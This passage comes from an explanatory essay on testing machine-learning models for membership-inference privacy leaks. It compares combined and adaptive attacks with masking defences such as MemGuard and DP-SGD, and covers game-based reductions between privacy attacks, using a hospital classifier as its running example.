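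They report that, compared with the top-performing attack on CIFAR-10, combining attacks raised the AUC by 36% and balanced accuracy by 24%, and found five times as many members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. (Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers when there are as many members as non-members.) The figures match the stability rule:

| Measure on CIFAR-10 | Best single run | Stability rule | Relative gain |
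|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.635 (loss trajectory) | 0.863 | 36% |
| Balanced accuracy | 59.6% (reference) | 77.0% | 29% |
| True positive rate at 0.1% false positives | 1.0% (reference) | 5.0% | Fivefold |

The percentages are relative gains, not percentage points, and no single attack was best on all three measures. The reported 24% gain in accuracy matches a comparison with 62.0%, the accuracy of difficulty calibration after combining its six runs. Compared with the best single run, the gain is 29%. The last row means that the combination found about 750 of the 15,000 members and wrongly flagged about 15 non-members, while the best single run found about 150 members.

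Some of this gain could come from repeating attacks, which averages out their random errors. But six runs of loss trajectory, combined by the same rule, found only 2.2% of members, and no other attack did better on its own. Adding the other attacks more than doubled that figure. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) makes a similar point about models that produce synthetic tables: a weak attack can be worth adding if its signal correlates little with the signals already in use.

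The size of the gain depends on the data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best combination raised the share of members found from 4.2% to 28% on CIFAR-100, but only from 0.8% to 1.4% on CINIC-10. On the Texas hospital records, the dataset most relevant to the clinic, the share rose from 7.8% to 16.5%.

Readers should be cautious about these numbers because, when the attacker's data came from a different source than the target's, each attack alone performed at chance, with an AUC of about 0.50, yet the combinations reached 0.78 to 0.80. This is possible in principle if the attacks' hits overlap differently from their mistakes. But the gain is surprisingly large for attacks that individually found almost nothing, and someone should replicate it before a checker relies on gains of this size. Wang and colleagues also set the cut-offs using the true list of members, which an outsider would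 not have.

Combining attacks need not take much more GPU time than running LiRA alone. One run of LiRA took 580 minutes, and training shadow models, which the reference attack could reuse, took 540 of them. Loss trajectory added 17 minutes and difficulty calibration added 5. Three runs of all four attacks found as many members as six runs, and took about 1,700 minutes instead of 3,500.

### Whether a stronger LiRA makes the others redundant

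A tester who uses LiRA might reply that these gains appeared only because Wang and colleagues ran LiRA with too few shadow models. If LiRA were close to the best possible attack, it would already find almost everyone another attack could expose, and adding attacks would waste computing time.

Some theory supports this view. In *White-box vs Black-box*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) derived the best possible membership attack under a few assumptions about how a trained model's parameters are distributed. That attack depends only on the loss, so access to the full confidence vector or the model's weights would not improve it. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) reports that LiRA is widely regarded as the closest practical approximation to a record's true vulnerability.

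The best experimental support for letting one attack stand for the others comes from Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*. They compared LiRA, using 256 shadow models, with the reference attack and RMIA on CIFAR-10. RMIA measures how much more confident the target is in a record than reference models are, then compares this excess with the excess for many other records. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found about 93% of the members that at least one of the three attacks found.

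The remaining 7% is about 180 of the 25,000 training images. Some of these may be due to chance, since two attacks that each flagged 0.1% of images at random would together pick about 50 members. Even so, Pollock and colleagues warn that a developer who looks only at LiRA's results could miss some people at risk.

LiRA also found far more members in this experiment, 9.7% compared with 0.5% for a single run in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Pollock and colleagues' target was more overfitted, which explains part of the difference, but the number of shadow models also matters. With only 16 shadow models, LiRA found 4.6% of the same target's members. Jebreel and colleagues cite work in which LiRA with two shadow models did little better than random guessing. A failed LiRA attack is therefore weak evidence unless the tester also reports the number of shadow models.

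Adding shadow models to LiRA eventually helps very little. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that going from 128 to 256 shadow models improved LiRA's AUC by only 0.2% against a small language model. They also found LiRA more effective than RMIA in that setting. But this plateau is LiRA's limit, and an attack that uses another signal could still do better.

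The 93% overlap has the same limitation. LiRA, RMIA and the reference attack all start from the model's confidence in the right answer and adjust it using other models. Pollock and colleagues did not compare them with attacks that use the full confidence vector, the labels the model gives altered inputs, or the loss trajectory. Wang and colleagues tested attacks that use those signals, but with a weaker LiRA. Neither experiment shows how much these attacks would add to a full-strength LiRA.

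When attacks share a signal, a result for one can carry over to another. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) tested the effect of adding copies or near-copies of a record to the training data. On 24 vulnerable records, LiRA had an AUC of 0.80 and RMIA 0.68 before the additions, and both fell to chance afterwards. A tester who had seen only LiRA fail would have been right to expect RMIA to fail too. However, the model could still have learned the record's contents from its copies.

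Different attacks may also identify the same models as risky but different people as at risk. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024) found that LiRA's and RMIA's success followed a similar curve as the number of training examples per category changed, although RMIA's results were noisier at low false positive rates. One attack may therefore be enough to choose between two settings, as Preen and Smith used LiRA to do, even if it can't reliably list the patients at risk.

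Even a strong LiRA attack does not detect the same images each time the experiment is repeated. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated their whole experiment 12 times on a well-regularised CIFAR-10 classifier, with 256 shadow models each time and a target false positive rate of 0.001%. For each repetition, they listed every image that LiRA detected in at least one of the trained models. Pairs of lists had an average Jaccard index of about 0.5. Of the 4,833 images that appeared on at least one list, only 367 (7.6%) appeared on all 12.

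Its rankings were steadier. When Jebreel and Sánchez ranked all 50,000 images by vulnerability, the rank correlation between two repetitions averaged 0.83. Images often moved in and out of the top 1%, but about 90% of those that dropped out stayed in the top 6%. A hospital that wants to give exposed patients extra protection would do better to protect a broad group near the top of the ranking than only those above a strict cut-off.

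Some of this instability reflects real differences between models. Wang and colleagues attacked the same target repeatedly, but Jebreel and Sánchez also retrained the targets, and one trained model may depend on Daniel's record when another does not. If the researcher retrains her classifier after the test, even with the same data and settings, the checker can't assume that the same patients are safe.

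Premise 1 is therefore reasonable if the tester gives LiRA a hundred or more shadow models and is concerned with attackers who use the model's confidence in the right answer. It is much weaker if she uses 20 or fewer, or if attackers may use other signals. If the model file is released, attackers will also have its parameters. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, showed that the earlier theoretical result does not hold for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, and that the best possible attack on models trained this way needs the parameters. Unlike LiRA, the attack they designed uses the parameters, but attacks of this kind have so far gained little in practice.

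## Defences that hide the signal the test reads

Premise 2 of the argument for relying on a single test is that hardening removed the leak itself, not just the signal the attack uses. LiRA uses the model's confidence in the right answer. In the earlier example, a typical model gives Daniel's emergency admission a 98% chance if it was trained on his record and a 73% chance if it was not. The researcher could make LiRA fail in two ways. She could train the model differently, so that Daniel's record hardly affects it and the probability is about 73% either way. Or she could leave the model as it is and add a filter that reports 75% whenever the true figure is above 50%.

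The filtered model depends on Daniel as much as before, and an attacker can detect this without seeing any true scores. Suppose the classifier is a logistic regression. It computes the score that LiRA uses as a weighted sum of a patient's details, and it predicts an admission when the score is above zero. Suppose each extra point on a blood test lowers the score by 0.5. If the researcher trained the model on Daniel, his score is about 4, and the attacker has to raise his blood result by eight points before the prediction changes to "no admission". If she did not, his score is about 1, and two points are enough. The attacker can therefore recover the score that the filter was supposed to hide by counting the points.

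### MemGuard

*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) is a well-studied filter of this kind. It was designed to stop an attacker who trains a classifier to tell members from non-members using the target's confidence scores. Small, carefully chosen changes to an input can fool a classifier, and MemGuard uses this weakness against the attacker's classifier.

The defender trains an attack classifier of her own, $g$, where $g(s)$ is the probability that a list of scores $s$ belongs to a member. MemGuard then handles each query in two steps:

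1. It searches for the smallest noise $r$ that makes $g(s+r) = 0.5$, so that the defender's classifier can only guess. The noisy scores must still add up to 1, and the highest score must stay with the same category.
2. It adds this noise with probability $p$ and otherwise returns the true scores. If $\lVert r \rVert_1$ is the total change to the scores and $B$ is the average change that the model's owner will tolerate, then

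$$p = \min\left(\frac{B}{\lVert r \rVert_1},\ 1\right).$$

Suppose the true scores for three categories are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and the noisy scores are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The top category is the same in both sets. The total change is 0.8, so if the budget allows an average change of 0.4, MemGuard adds the noise half the time. It always gives the same answer to the same query, because an attacker who saw both sets of scores might work out which was true.

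Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on location records, Texas hospital discharge records and tissue images from cancer patients. On the location data, the strongest attack was right 81.1% of the time without a defence. When MemGuard made an average change of about 0.8, the accuracy of every attack they tried fell to 50%, which is chance when half the records are members.

Their own figures show how much leakage was left. The location model predicted the right category for all of its training records but for only 60.3% of other records. MemGuard never changes the predicted category, so it leaves this difference exactly as it was. An attacker who simply calls a record a member whenever the model gets it right would succeed in

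$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1.000 - 0.603}{2} \approx 70\%$$

of cases. This is the gap attack, which Yeom and colleagues had already described.

Jia and colleagues considered attackers who know about MemGuard. One of their adapted attacks trained its classifier on noisy scores as well as clean ones, and another rounded every score to one decimal place. But both relied on the scores, which are the only thing MemGuard changes.

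### What the labels still reveal

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) named this kind of defence "confidence masking" in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* and designed attacks that need only the predicted category, or label. As in the blood test example, the label tends to stay the same under larger changes to a record if the model was trained on that record, so an attacker can alter a record and measure how much change it takes to switch the label.

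They measured this for images by rotating or shifting the picture slightly and checking whether the label changed. They also estimated the target record's distance from the decision boundary, the line where the model's prediction changes, by starting from an input with a different label and moving it along the boundary towards the record. For tables, they added random noise to the numbers or flipped some of the yes/no entries, and counted how often the label stayed the same.

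The table shows each attack's accuracy on four tabular datasets, with equal numbers of members and non-members. Choquette-Choo and colleagues used the strongest form of MemGuard, which may change the scores by any amount as long as the label stays the same.

| Dataset | Gap attack | Confidence attack, no defence | Confidence attack, MemGuard | Noise attack, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
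| Texas hospital records | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location records | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Census records (Adult) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

MemGuard made the confidence attack useless and had no effect on the noise attack. On the census records, though, the noise attack did no better than the gap attack, so it revealed little about membership beyond what the model's mistakes already showed.

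These results are old, and the models were badly overfitted, partly because Choquette-Choo and colleagues kept the small training sets of earlier work. The noise attack used 10,000 queries per record, and the table reports average accuracy, not success at a low false positive rate. The results still show that a confidence attack's accuracy can fall to chance while the model leaks as much as before.

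The gap attack also gives testers a simple check. If a confidence attack does significantly worse than the gap attack, Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend treating this as a sign of masking. Suppose the hospital's classifier is right about 95% of its training patients and 85% of others. The gap attack would then be right 55% of the time. If an attack that has access to the confidence scores is right only 50% of the time, the tester should check whether the defence is masking the signal in those scores.

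### Masking through training

A defence that changes the model itself can still hide a signal. Adversarial regularisation trains a classifier and a membership attack together, and rewards the classifier when the attack fails. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found settings where the confidence attack came within 3 percentage points of chance. Their label-only attacks did much better, because the model was still noticeably more accurate on its training data. The defence had some effect, since the label-only attacks gained no more than 3 points over the gap attack. But a tester who ran only the confidence attack would have overestimated the protection.

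Ordinary hardening can also weaken one signal and strengthen another. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained image classifiers on shifted copies of each picture, a common way to reduce overfitting. Shifts of up to five pixels raised accuracy on new images from 49.7% to 58.7% and weakened the confidence attack. But they strengthened an attack that queried the shifted copies, because the model had learned to recognise those too. A tester who queried only the original images would have concluded that the model had become more private.

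Of the defences the researchers tried, only strong regularisation and DP-SGD consistently weakened every attack, and both made the models noticeably less accurate. DP-SGD reduced accuracy much less when they started from a model already trained on other images.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. For a membership attack, this usually means training the shadow models with the same defence as the target, so that the attacker learns what members look like under that defence. If the defence makes a signal useless, the attacker must also find another part of the model's behaviour that still depends on the record. Against MemGuard, that means using the predicted labels.

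*Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) and *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) use "adaptive" differently, to mean what Carlini and colleagues call an online attack, in which the attacker may train shadow models on the record in question. Calling an attack adaptive in this sense does not indicate whether the attacker took the defence into account.

### Five defences tested again

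In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr re-tested five defences and found that some earlier tests had used the wrong attack and most had averaged their results over all records.

They illustrate the problem with averages using an extreme case, a "model" that outputs 1 if Daniel was in the training data and 0 if he was not. It exposes Daniel completely, but an attack on it finds only one of the clinic's 10,000 patients, or 0.01%. Adding another 10,000 patients would halve that figure without making Daniel any safer.

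A milder version of this occurs in real models. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 classifiers trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, the image dataset from the earlier experiments. Averaged over all images, LiRA found about 4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They then calculated the rates for each image separately, using many models trained with and without it. LiRA identified the most exposed image as a member in 99.9% of the models trained with it and in at most 0.1% of those trained without it.

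Training 20,000 models for every test is impractical, so the evaluation used 500 canaries, records planted because they are likely to be especially exposed. Images with random wrong labels worked well for ordinary classifiers, and 64 models were then enough to come close to the result for the most exposed image. Choosing the 500 most exposed real images would have given 63%, because exposure falls off quickly after the first few.

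The table compares LiRA's average result on ordinary images with the result of an attack on canaries, both adapted to the defence where necessary. The middle columns show the percentage of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Defence | How it works | Ordinary images, LiRA | Canaries, adapted test | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Trains for less confident predictions, then replaces the scores with random ones in the same order | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.3% |
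| RelaxLoss | Stops training from fitting the data too closely | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.9% |
| SELENA | Trains many models on parts of the data, then a final model that imitates, for each record, only those that had not seen it | 6.8% | 52.7% | 93.1% |
| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | Learns image features without labels, then trains a simple classifier on them | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.2% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | The same, with a different way of learning features | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
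| Data-free distillation | Trains the final model only on synthetic images | 1.3% | 72.2% | 92.4% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for at least 88% accuracy | Limits each record's gradient and adds noise | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for 91% accuracy | The same, with less protection | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| No defence | | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.5% |

Of the five defences, data-free distillation has the lowest attack success rate on ordinary images and one of the highest on canaries. Its final model is trained only on synthetic images, so some researchers had judged its privacy by checking that these looked unlike the originals. Aerni and colleagues broke it with ordinary LiRA, as they did RelaxLoss and SELENA. The earlier rates for these three defences were low mainly because the tests averaged over images that were never at much risk of being identified.

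HAMP uses confidence masking. Aerni and colleagues queried the model with 18 flipped or shifted copies of each image, recorded which ones it labelled correctly, and used shadow models to learn the pattern that members produce. This attack found almost three times as many members as LiRA on ordinary images, and it raised the share found by more than ten percentage points on canaries.

Self-supervised learning was not designed as a privacy defence, but it shows how an unusual training method can defeat a standard attack. Most of the model learns without labels, by giving similar internal descriptions to altered copies of the same image. LiRA looks at confidence in the label, which only the last layer has learned. Aerni and colleagues instead measured how similar the descriptions of two altered copies were, since they should be more alike for an image the model has trained on. (The canary figures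 for these two models assume an attacker who has the weights.)

SELENA came with a proof that its group of models reveals nothing about a record to someone who queries that record alone. But a record can also leak through similar records. If Daniel attended the clinic twice with almost identical details and was later admitted only once, the models that were not trained on one visit might have been trained on the other, and could pass its outcome on to the final model. With wrongly labelled canaries, LiRA found 13.8% of members, rising to 52.7% when each had a duplicate that was in the training data half the time and 99.7% when the duplicate was always there. SELENA's designers had thought such records unlikely, but Aerni and colleagues found natural examples in CIFAR-10, including a bird labelled "airplane" that closely resembled another bird.

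Among defences with similar accuracy, DP-SGD did best, even though Aerni and colleagues had added so little noise that its mathematical guarantee was meaningless (epsilon was above 3,000). At about 88% accuracy, it exposed roughly a tenth as many canaries as HAMP. Earlier papers had made their defences look better by comparing them with versions of DP-SGD that were less than 80% accurate. But DP-SGD's advantage disappears when accuracy matters most. At about 92% accuracy, it exposed 63.2% of canaries, more than SELENA did at 93%.

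These results come from one image dataset and depend on the choice of canaries. The clinic will have some unusual patients and some repeat visits, which would barely affect an average over 10,000 people, so canaries are needed to test for them, although a critic could say that a wrongly labelled picture with a duplicate is too artificial to represent a patient. A stronger attack could also make DP-SGD's result worse. Aerni and colleagues knew of no attack on its finished models that beat LiRA, but with epsilon in the thousands, no theorem rules one out.

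### Later evaluations

Work since 2024 supports the findings that DP-SGD is a strong practical defence and that fixed attacks make the other defences look stronger than they are. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* introduced two stronger attacks and still found DP-SGD effective. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* soon improved on one of them, finding over nine times as many members of a clothing-image dataset at a false positive rate of 0.001%, with 5% of the computation. A defence that barely resists current attacks may therefore soon fail against newer ones.

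*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tested defences for tokenizers, the components that split text into pieces for a language model. Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from a body of text, so the vocabulary can reveal what that text contained. Removing the most revealing pieces cut a fixed attack's AUC to 0.548, close to chance, but an attack that looked for traces of the removal in how text was split reached 0.694. Removing rare pieces worked better, though removing about 115,000 of them still left the best adaptive attack with an AUC of about 0.591.

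The same thing happens when attackers have a different aim and much more access. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested nine defences against attackers who have a face recognition model's weights and try to reconstruct the faces it learned. The attacker uses the model's gradients to repeatedly adjust the input to an image generator until the model confidently recognises the chosen person in the generated image. Some defences weaken or distort these gradients, so the standard attack gets stuck.

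Smith, Torp and Breuer made only two changes to the attack. They replaced the function that measures its progress and made each adjustment up to ten times as large. The share of reconstructions that a separate classifier matched to the right person rose from 10.5% to 69.2% against a defence called NegLS, and from 40.1% to 87.3% against another called Trap-MID. Even the undefended model leaked more than the standard test had shown, with the share rising from 82.3% to 96.9%.

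The result for one defence, RoLSS-SSF, rose only slightly on a dataset of celebrity photographs, from 3.9% to 4.5%. But its model recognised 42.8% of new photographs, compared with 84.5% for the undefended model, so it may have had much less to leak.

The scoring can also hide a leak. For one model, the standard classifier matched 43.0% of the reconstructed faces to the right person, while a classifier trained to rely on more visible features matched 90.1% of the same images. A tester who adapts the attack but keeps a poor scoring method can still wrongly report that the model is safe.

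### When the defence has trained on the test

MemGuard and adversarial regularisation both use a membership attack to build the defence. In *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2020) went further and designed one filter against two attacks. The filter learns what scores look like for people outside the training data and rewrites every list of scores to resemble those scores. It can also be trained against a model that tries to reconstruct the input from the scores.

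Yang and colleagues reported that a filter specialised against one of these attacks also weakened the other. Both attacks use the same confidence scores, so removing detail from the scores hinders both. The result therefore gives little support for using a single test for several attacks. Choquette-Choo and colleagues class the filter as confidence masking and expect it to fail against label-only attacks, though they did not test it.

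The release test loses much of its value if the defence has trained on it. How much a pass should reassure the checker depends on how often unsafe models would pass too. Suppose half of all submitted models are unsafe, and that the test passes 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. A model that passes is then safe with probability

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.20} \approx 83\%.$$

Now suppose researchers use a filter designed to beat this test, and 90% of unsafe models pass. The probability that a passing model is safe falls to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, so the checker learns almost nothing from a pass, even though the test report looks the same as before.

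A researcher can do this unintentionally. If she trains 50 versions of her classifier, runs LiRA on each and submits the one with the lowest score, she has also selected for whatever makes LiRA fail. The version she submits may be the one that depends least on individual patients, or it may be one that LiRA works poorly on. The risk is smaller if she chose among settings known to limit each patient's influence, such as larger leaves in a decision tree, than if she chose among ways of altering the scores. In either case, the checker needs to know that she used the test to choose, and the result of an attack she did not use would be more informative.

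### When masking is worth having

Defenders of masking can reply that these attacks ignore how people will use the model. If the hospital keeps the file on its own server and shows outsiders only filtered answers, a label-only attacker has less information than LiRA needs and must work harder to use it.

Some evidence supports these defences. *OSLO* (2024) notes that existing label-only attacks typically need many queries and struggle to find many members at low false positive rates. Aerni and colleagues' results for HAMP also show a benefit. With the filter removed, LiRA run on the true scores found more than twice as many canaries as their label-only attack found with the filter in place. They suspect that a more intensive label-only attack would close the gap, but they did not run one. *OSLO* also proposes a "one-shot" label-only attack, so the need for many queries may not limit attackers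 for long.

A limit on queries protects some patients more than others. In Choquette-Choo and colleagues' experiments on images, an attack using about 2,500 queries per record matched the best confidence attack. Suppose the hospital allows each user 1,000 queries a day. Checking all 10,000 patients would take one user 68 years, but Daniel's employer, checking only his record, would need two and a half days. At the prices Choquette-Choo and colleagues quote for a commercial service, those queries would cost the employer about 25 cents. The employer could also open several accounts, unless the hospital verifies who its users are.

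The checker can therefore give masking some credit if all of the following hold:

- Outsiders can reach the model only through the filter, and cannot get the true scores from logs, error messages or another version of the service.
- Repeated or slightly altered queries do not let an attacker work out the true scores.
- The hospital can enforce its query limit on people and organisations, whatever number of accounts they open.
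- The tester has attacked the filtered service with label-only methods, within that query limit, and has looked at the most exposed patients as well as the average.

Under these conditions, the checker relies on the hospital to control access for as long as the service runs, whereas DP-SGD's protection is part of the model and remains when someone moves the model file.

Releasing the weights removes whatever protection the filter gave. An attacker with the file can run the model on her own computer and read the true scores, as Choquette-Choo and colleagues point out. If the researcher packages the filter with the model, the attacker can delete the filter. Jia and colleagues designed MemGuard for attackers with only black-box access, but they list phone apps among its possible uses. In an app, the protection lasts only until someone extracts the model.

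Our researcher wants to take her classifier out of the secure environment, so the tester should remove any filter before running LiRA and also attack the parts of the model that the service would have hidden. For the self-supervised MoCo model, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the adapted attack found 3.6% of members on ordinary images from the outputs and 23.6% with the weights.

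## What resistance to membership inference implies in theory

Premise 3 of the argument for relying on a single test is that an attacker who cannot infer membership cannot learn anything else that matters. Suppose the hospital somehow knew that no membership attack on its classifier could work, including attacks not yet invented. Whether the classifier would also be safe from attribute inference, reconstruction and property inference is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on the attack.

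Izzo, Yoon and colleagues (2022) support the premise in *Provable Membership Inference Privacy*. They describe membership inference as one of the simplest tasks for an attacker and conclude that provable protection against it is a strong guarantee. Salem and colleagues made the question precise by writing each attack as a game and working out when a winning strategy for one game yields a winning strategy for another.

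### The membership game

A privacy game is an experiment between a challenger, who trains the model and keeps a secret, and an attacker, who tries to guess the secret. Cryptographers have long used such games to state exactly what an attacker knows and what counts as success. The membership game of Yeom and colleagues goes like this:

1. The challenger draws a training set $S$ of $n$ records at random from a population $\mathcal{D}$, such as everyone who might attend the HIV clinic.
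2. She flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, she picks a record $z$ at random from $S$. If it lands tails, she draws a new record $z$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. She trains a model $\theta$ on $S$.
4. She gives the attacker $z$, $\theta$, the training algorithm, the number $n$ and a full description of $\mathcal{D}$.
5. The attacker guesses how the coin landed.

The attacker's advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv} = 2\Pr[\text{the guess is right}] - 1,$$

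so an attacker who is right 55% of the time has an advantage of 0.10.

The rules give the attacker the model's weights, unlimited computing time and perfect knowledge of the population, but none of the other training records. This restriction matters a great deal for reconstruction.

The new record in step 2 may already be in the training set. Excluding such cases can let the attacker win without looking at the model. Suppose half of all patients had the same record. That record would almost certainly be in the training set, so the challenger could never use it as a non-member. An attacker who said "member" whenever he saw it would have an advantage of about 0.5 against any model. Real patient records are rarely identical, so excluding these cases or not makes little difference to the hospital.

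The game also averages over patients, because the challenger picks $z$ at random. An advantage of 0.05 could therefore mean that about 500 of the clinic's patients are completely exposed and the rest not at all. Salem and colleagues describe a stricter version in which the attacker chooses the record, and a limit on the attacker's advantage in that version protects unusual patients too.

### Reductions and separations

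A reduction is a method for turning any successful attack of one kind into a successful attack of another kind. Salem and colleagues say that game $G_1$ reduces to game $G_2$ if there is a constant $c > 0$ such that, for every attacker $A$ in $G_2$, some attacker $B$ in $G_1$ has

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{G_1}(B) \ge c \cdot \mathrm{Adv}_{G_2}(A).$$

A game is $p$-resilient if every attacker's advantage in it is below $p$. If $G_1$ is $p$-resilient and reduces to $G_2$, then $G_2$ is $p/c$-resilient. Otherwise, someone could turn an attacker with an advantage of at least $p/c$ in $G_2$ into one with an advantage of at least $p$ in $G_1$.

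For premise 3, $G_1$ is the membership game and $G_2$ is whatever other attack the checker fears. The size of the constant $c$ matters as much as its existence. With $c = 1$, a limit of 0.05 on membership advantage also limits the other attack's advantage to 0.05. With $c = 0.01$, the limit on the other attack's advantage becomes 5, which is useless because no advantage can exceed 1.

A separation is a constructed example that resists one attack and falls to another, so no general reduction can connect the two. Salem and colleagues found a reduction or a separation for every pair of games they studied. These are the relations that involve membership:

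| If no attacker does well at | does it follow that no attacker does well at | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Attribute inference, as Yeom and colleagues measure it | Yes, with the same limit |
| Attribute inference, measured that way | Membership inference | Yes, but the limit grows by a factor of $m$, the number of possible values of the attribute |
| Membership inference | Reconstruction by someone who knows all the other records | No |
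| Reconstruction by someone who knows all the other records | Membership inference | Yes, but the limit grows by a factor equal to the number of possible records |
| Membership inference | Property inference | No |
| Property inference | Membership inference | No |

### Attribute inference

The attribute game follows the same steps, except that the attacker sees only part of the record and has to guess a missing value. As before, his advantage is his success rate on members minus his success rate on non-members.

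Suppose an attacker correctly guesses whether a patient has hepatitis C for 80% of members and 75% of non-members. His attribute advantage is the difference, 0.05. Yeom and colleagues turn this into a membership attack. The attacker takes Daniel's complete record, hides the hepatitis C entry and runs the attribute attack on the rest. If the guess matches the hidden entry, he says that Daniel is a member. He says this for 80% of members and 75% of non-members, so his membership advantage is also 0.05. Therefore, if no membership attacker can reach an advantage of 0.05, no attribute attacker can either.

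The conversion in the other direction loses more of the attacker's advantage. Suppose an attacker who can infer membership knows everything in Daniel's record except which of $m$ drugs he takes. The attacker can pick one of the drugs at random, add it to the record and test whether the completed record was in the training data. If the test is positive, the attacker reports that drug, and otherwise gives up. The attacker picks the right drug with probability $1/m$, so the attribute advantage is only $1/m$ of the membership advantage. If there are ten drugs, a limit of 0.05 on attribute advantage implies only that membership advantage is at most 0.5.

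A hospital that can prove only one kind of resilience should therefore choose resilience to membership inference, as premise 3 suggests. In practice the gap may be smaller than $1/m$ implies, because the attacker can guess more than once. Yeom and colleagues also tried an attack that tests every possible value and reports the most common one that the membership attack accepts. They proved nothing about its advantage, but in their early experiments it often did much better than an established attribute attack when the model was badly overfitted.

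### Patterns that expose everyone

This result protects patients less than it appears to, because Yeom and colleagues measure attribute advantage as the difference between the attacker's success on members and on non-members. Suppose the hospital's classifier lets Daniel's employer guess hepatitis C status correctly for 95% of members and 95% of non-members. The attribute advantage is zero, and resistance to membership inference does not prevent the attack. The employer still learns with considerable confidence that Daniel has hepatitis C.

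Yeom and colleagues' own analysis shows how this can happen. They studied a model that predicts a number, such as a drug dose, and an attacker who knows the true number and tries both possible values of a yes/no attribute to see which fits better. Write $\tau$ for the change in the prediction when the attribute changes, and $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_D$ for the typical size of the model's errors on members and on everyone else. If the errors follow a bell curve and the two values are equally common, the attacker's advantage is

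$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sigma_S}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sigma_D}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

An attribute inference attack can become far more accurate while its measured advantage almost disappears. Suppose an overfitted model's typical error is 1 on members and 2 on other people. If the attribute shifts the prediction by 2, the attacker infers it correctly for 84% of members and 69% of others, an advantage of 0.15. If it shifts the prediction by 10, the attacker is correct for nearly all members and 99% of others, and the advantage falls to about 0.006.

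Yeom and colleagues also considered measuring the attacker's advantage against the success rate of the best guesser who has no access to the model. If that guesser would be right about hepatitis C 70% of the time, an attacker who is right about 95% of members has an advantage of 0.25. They preferred to subtract the attacker's success rate on non-members because, under the other measure, a model would look leakier just because it had learned a real medical pattern. Their reductions depend on that choice, and they left open what happens under the other measure.

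People disagree about whether such a guess violates anyone's privacy. Izzo and colleagues mention the argument that inferring attributes is the whole purpose of statistics and so should not count as a violation. Salem and colleagues leave the decision to the model's owner, and give a separate version of the game for owners who care about the whole population. The argument that it isn't a violation has some force, because the employer's guess would be about as good if Daniel had never let the hospital use his record. For the same reason, hardening that limits the influence of individual records won't prevent the guess. The checker has to decide whether the pattern is too sensitive to release, and a membership test provides no information about that.

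### Reconstruction

An attacker can sometimes reconstruct a person's record without being able to tell that it was in the training data. Salem and colleagues show this with a simple "model" that adds up one yes/no entry from every record and publishes the total.

Suppose the hospital publishes how many of its 10,000 patients have hepatitis C, and about half do. An attacker who wants to know whether Daniel is one of the 10,000 learns almost nothing from this count, because Daniel changes it by at most one, while chance variation in who attends the hospital typically changes it by about 50. Salem and colleagues prove that no membership attacker's advantage exceeds $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of patients in the dataset. This limit is 0.01 here and shrinks as the dataset grows.

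An attacker who knows the other 9,999 entries can subtract their sum from the published total and recover Daniel's entry exactly, even though the risk measured by the membership game was at most 0.01.

One counterexample rules out a general reduction, even though a published total is hardly a machine learning model. Real models also contain such figures. For example, the 30% admission rate in Daniel's ten-patient leaf lets anyone who knows the other nine patients' outcomes work out his.

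The two results differ because the membership attacker knows only the population's distribution, while the reconstruction attacker knows every training record except one. Salem and colleagues therefore consider a "strong" membership game, in which the attacker also knows the other $n-1$ records. He receives two candidates, $z_0$ and $z_1$, and must say which one the challenger added to those records before training.

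In this game the link to reconstruction returns. Suppose a reconstruction attack recovers the missing record with probability $\gamma$, closely enough that the result is less than half as far from the true record as the two candidates are from each other. The membership attacker runs it and chooses the candidate nearer to the result. Whenever the reconstruction succeeds, he chooses correctly, so his advantage is at least

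$$2\gamma - 1.$$

Suppose the missing record is equally likely to be either of two candidates. A reconstruction attack that works 95% of the time then gives a strong membership attacker an advantage of at least 0.90. If no strong membership attacker has an advantage above 0.05, no one can reconstruct the record more than 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. On the published total, where the ordinary membership attacker failed, the strong attacker is always right if the candidates have different entries.

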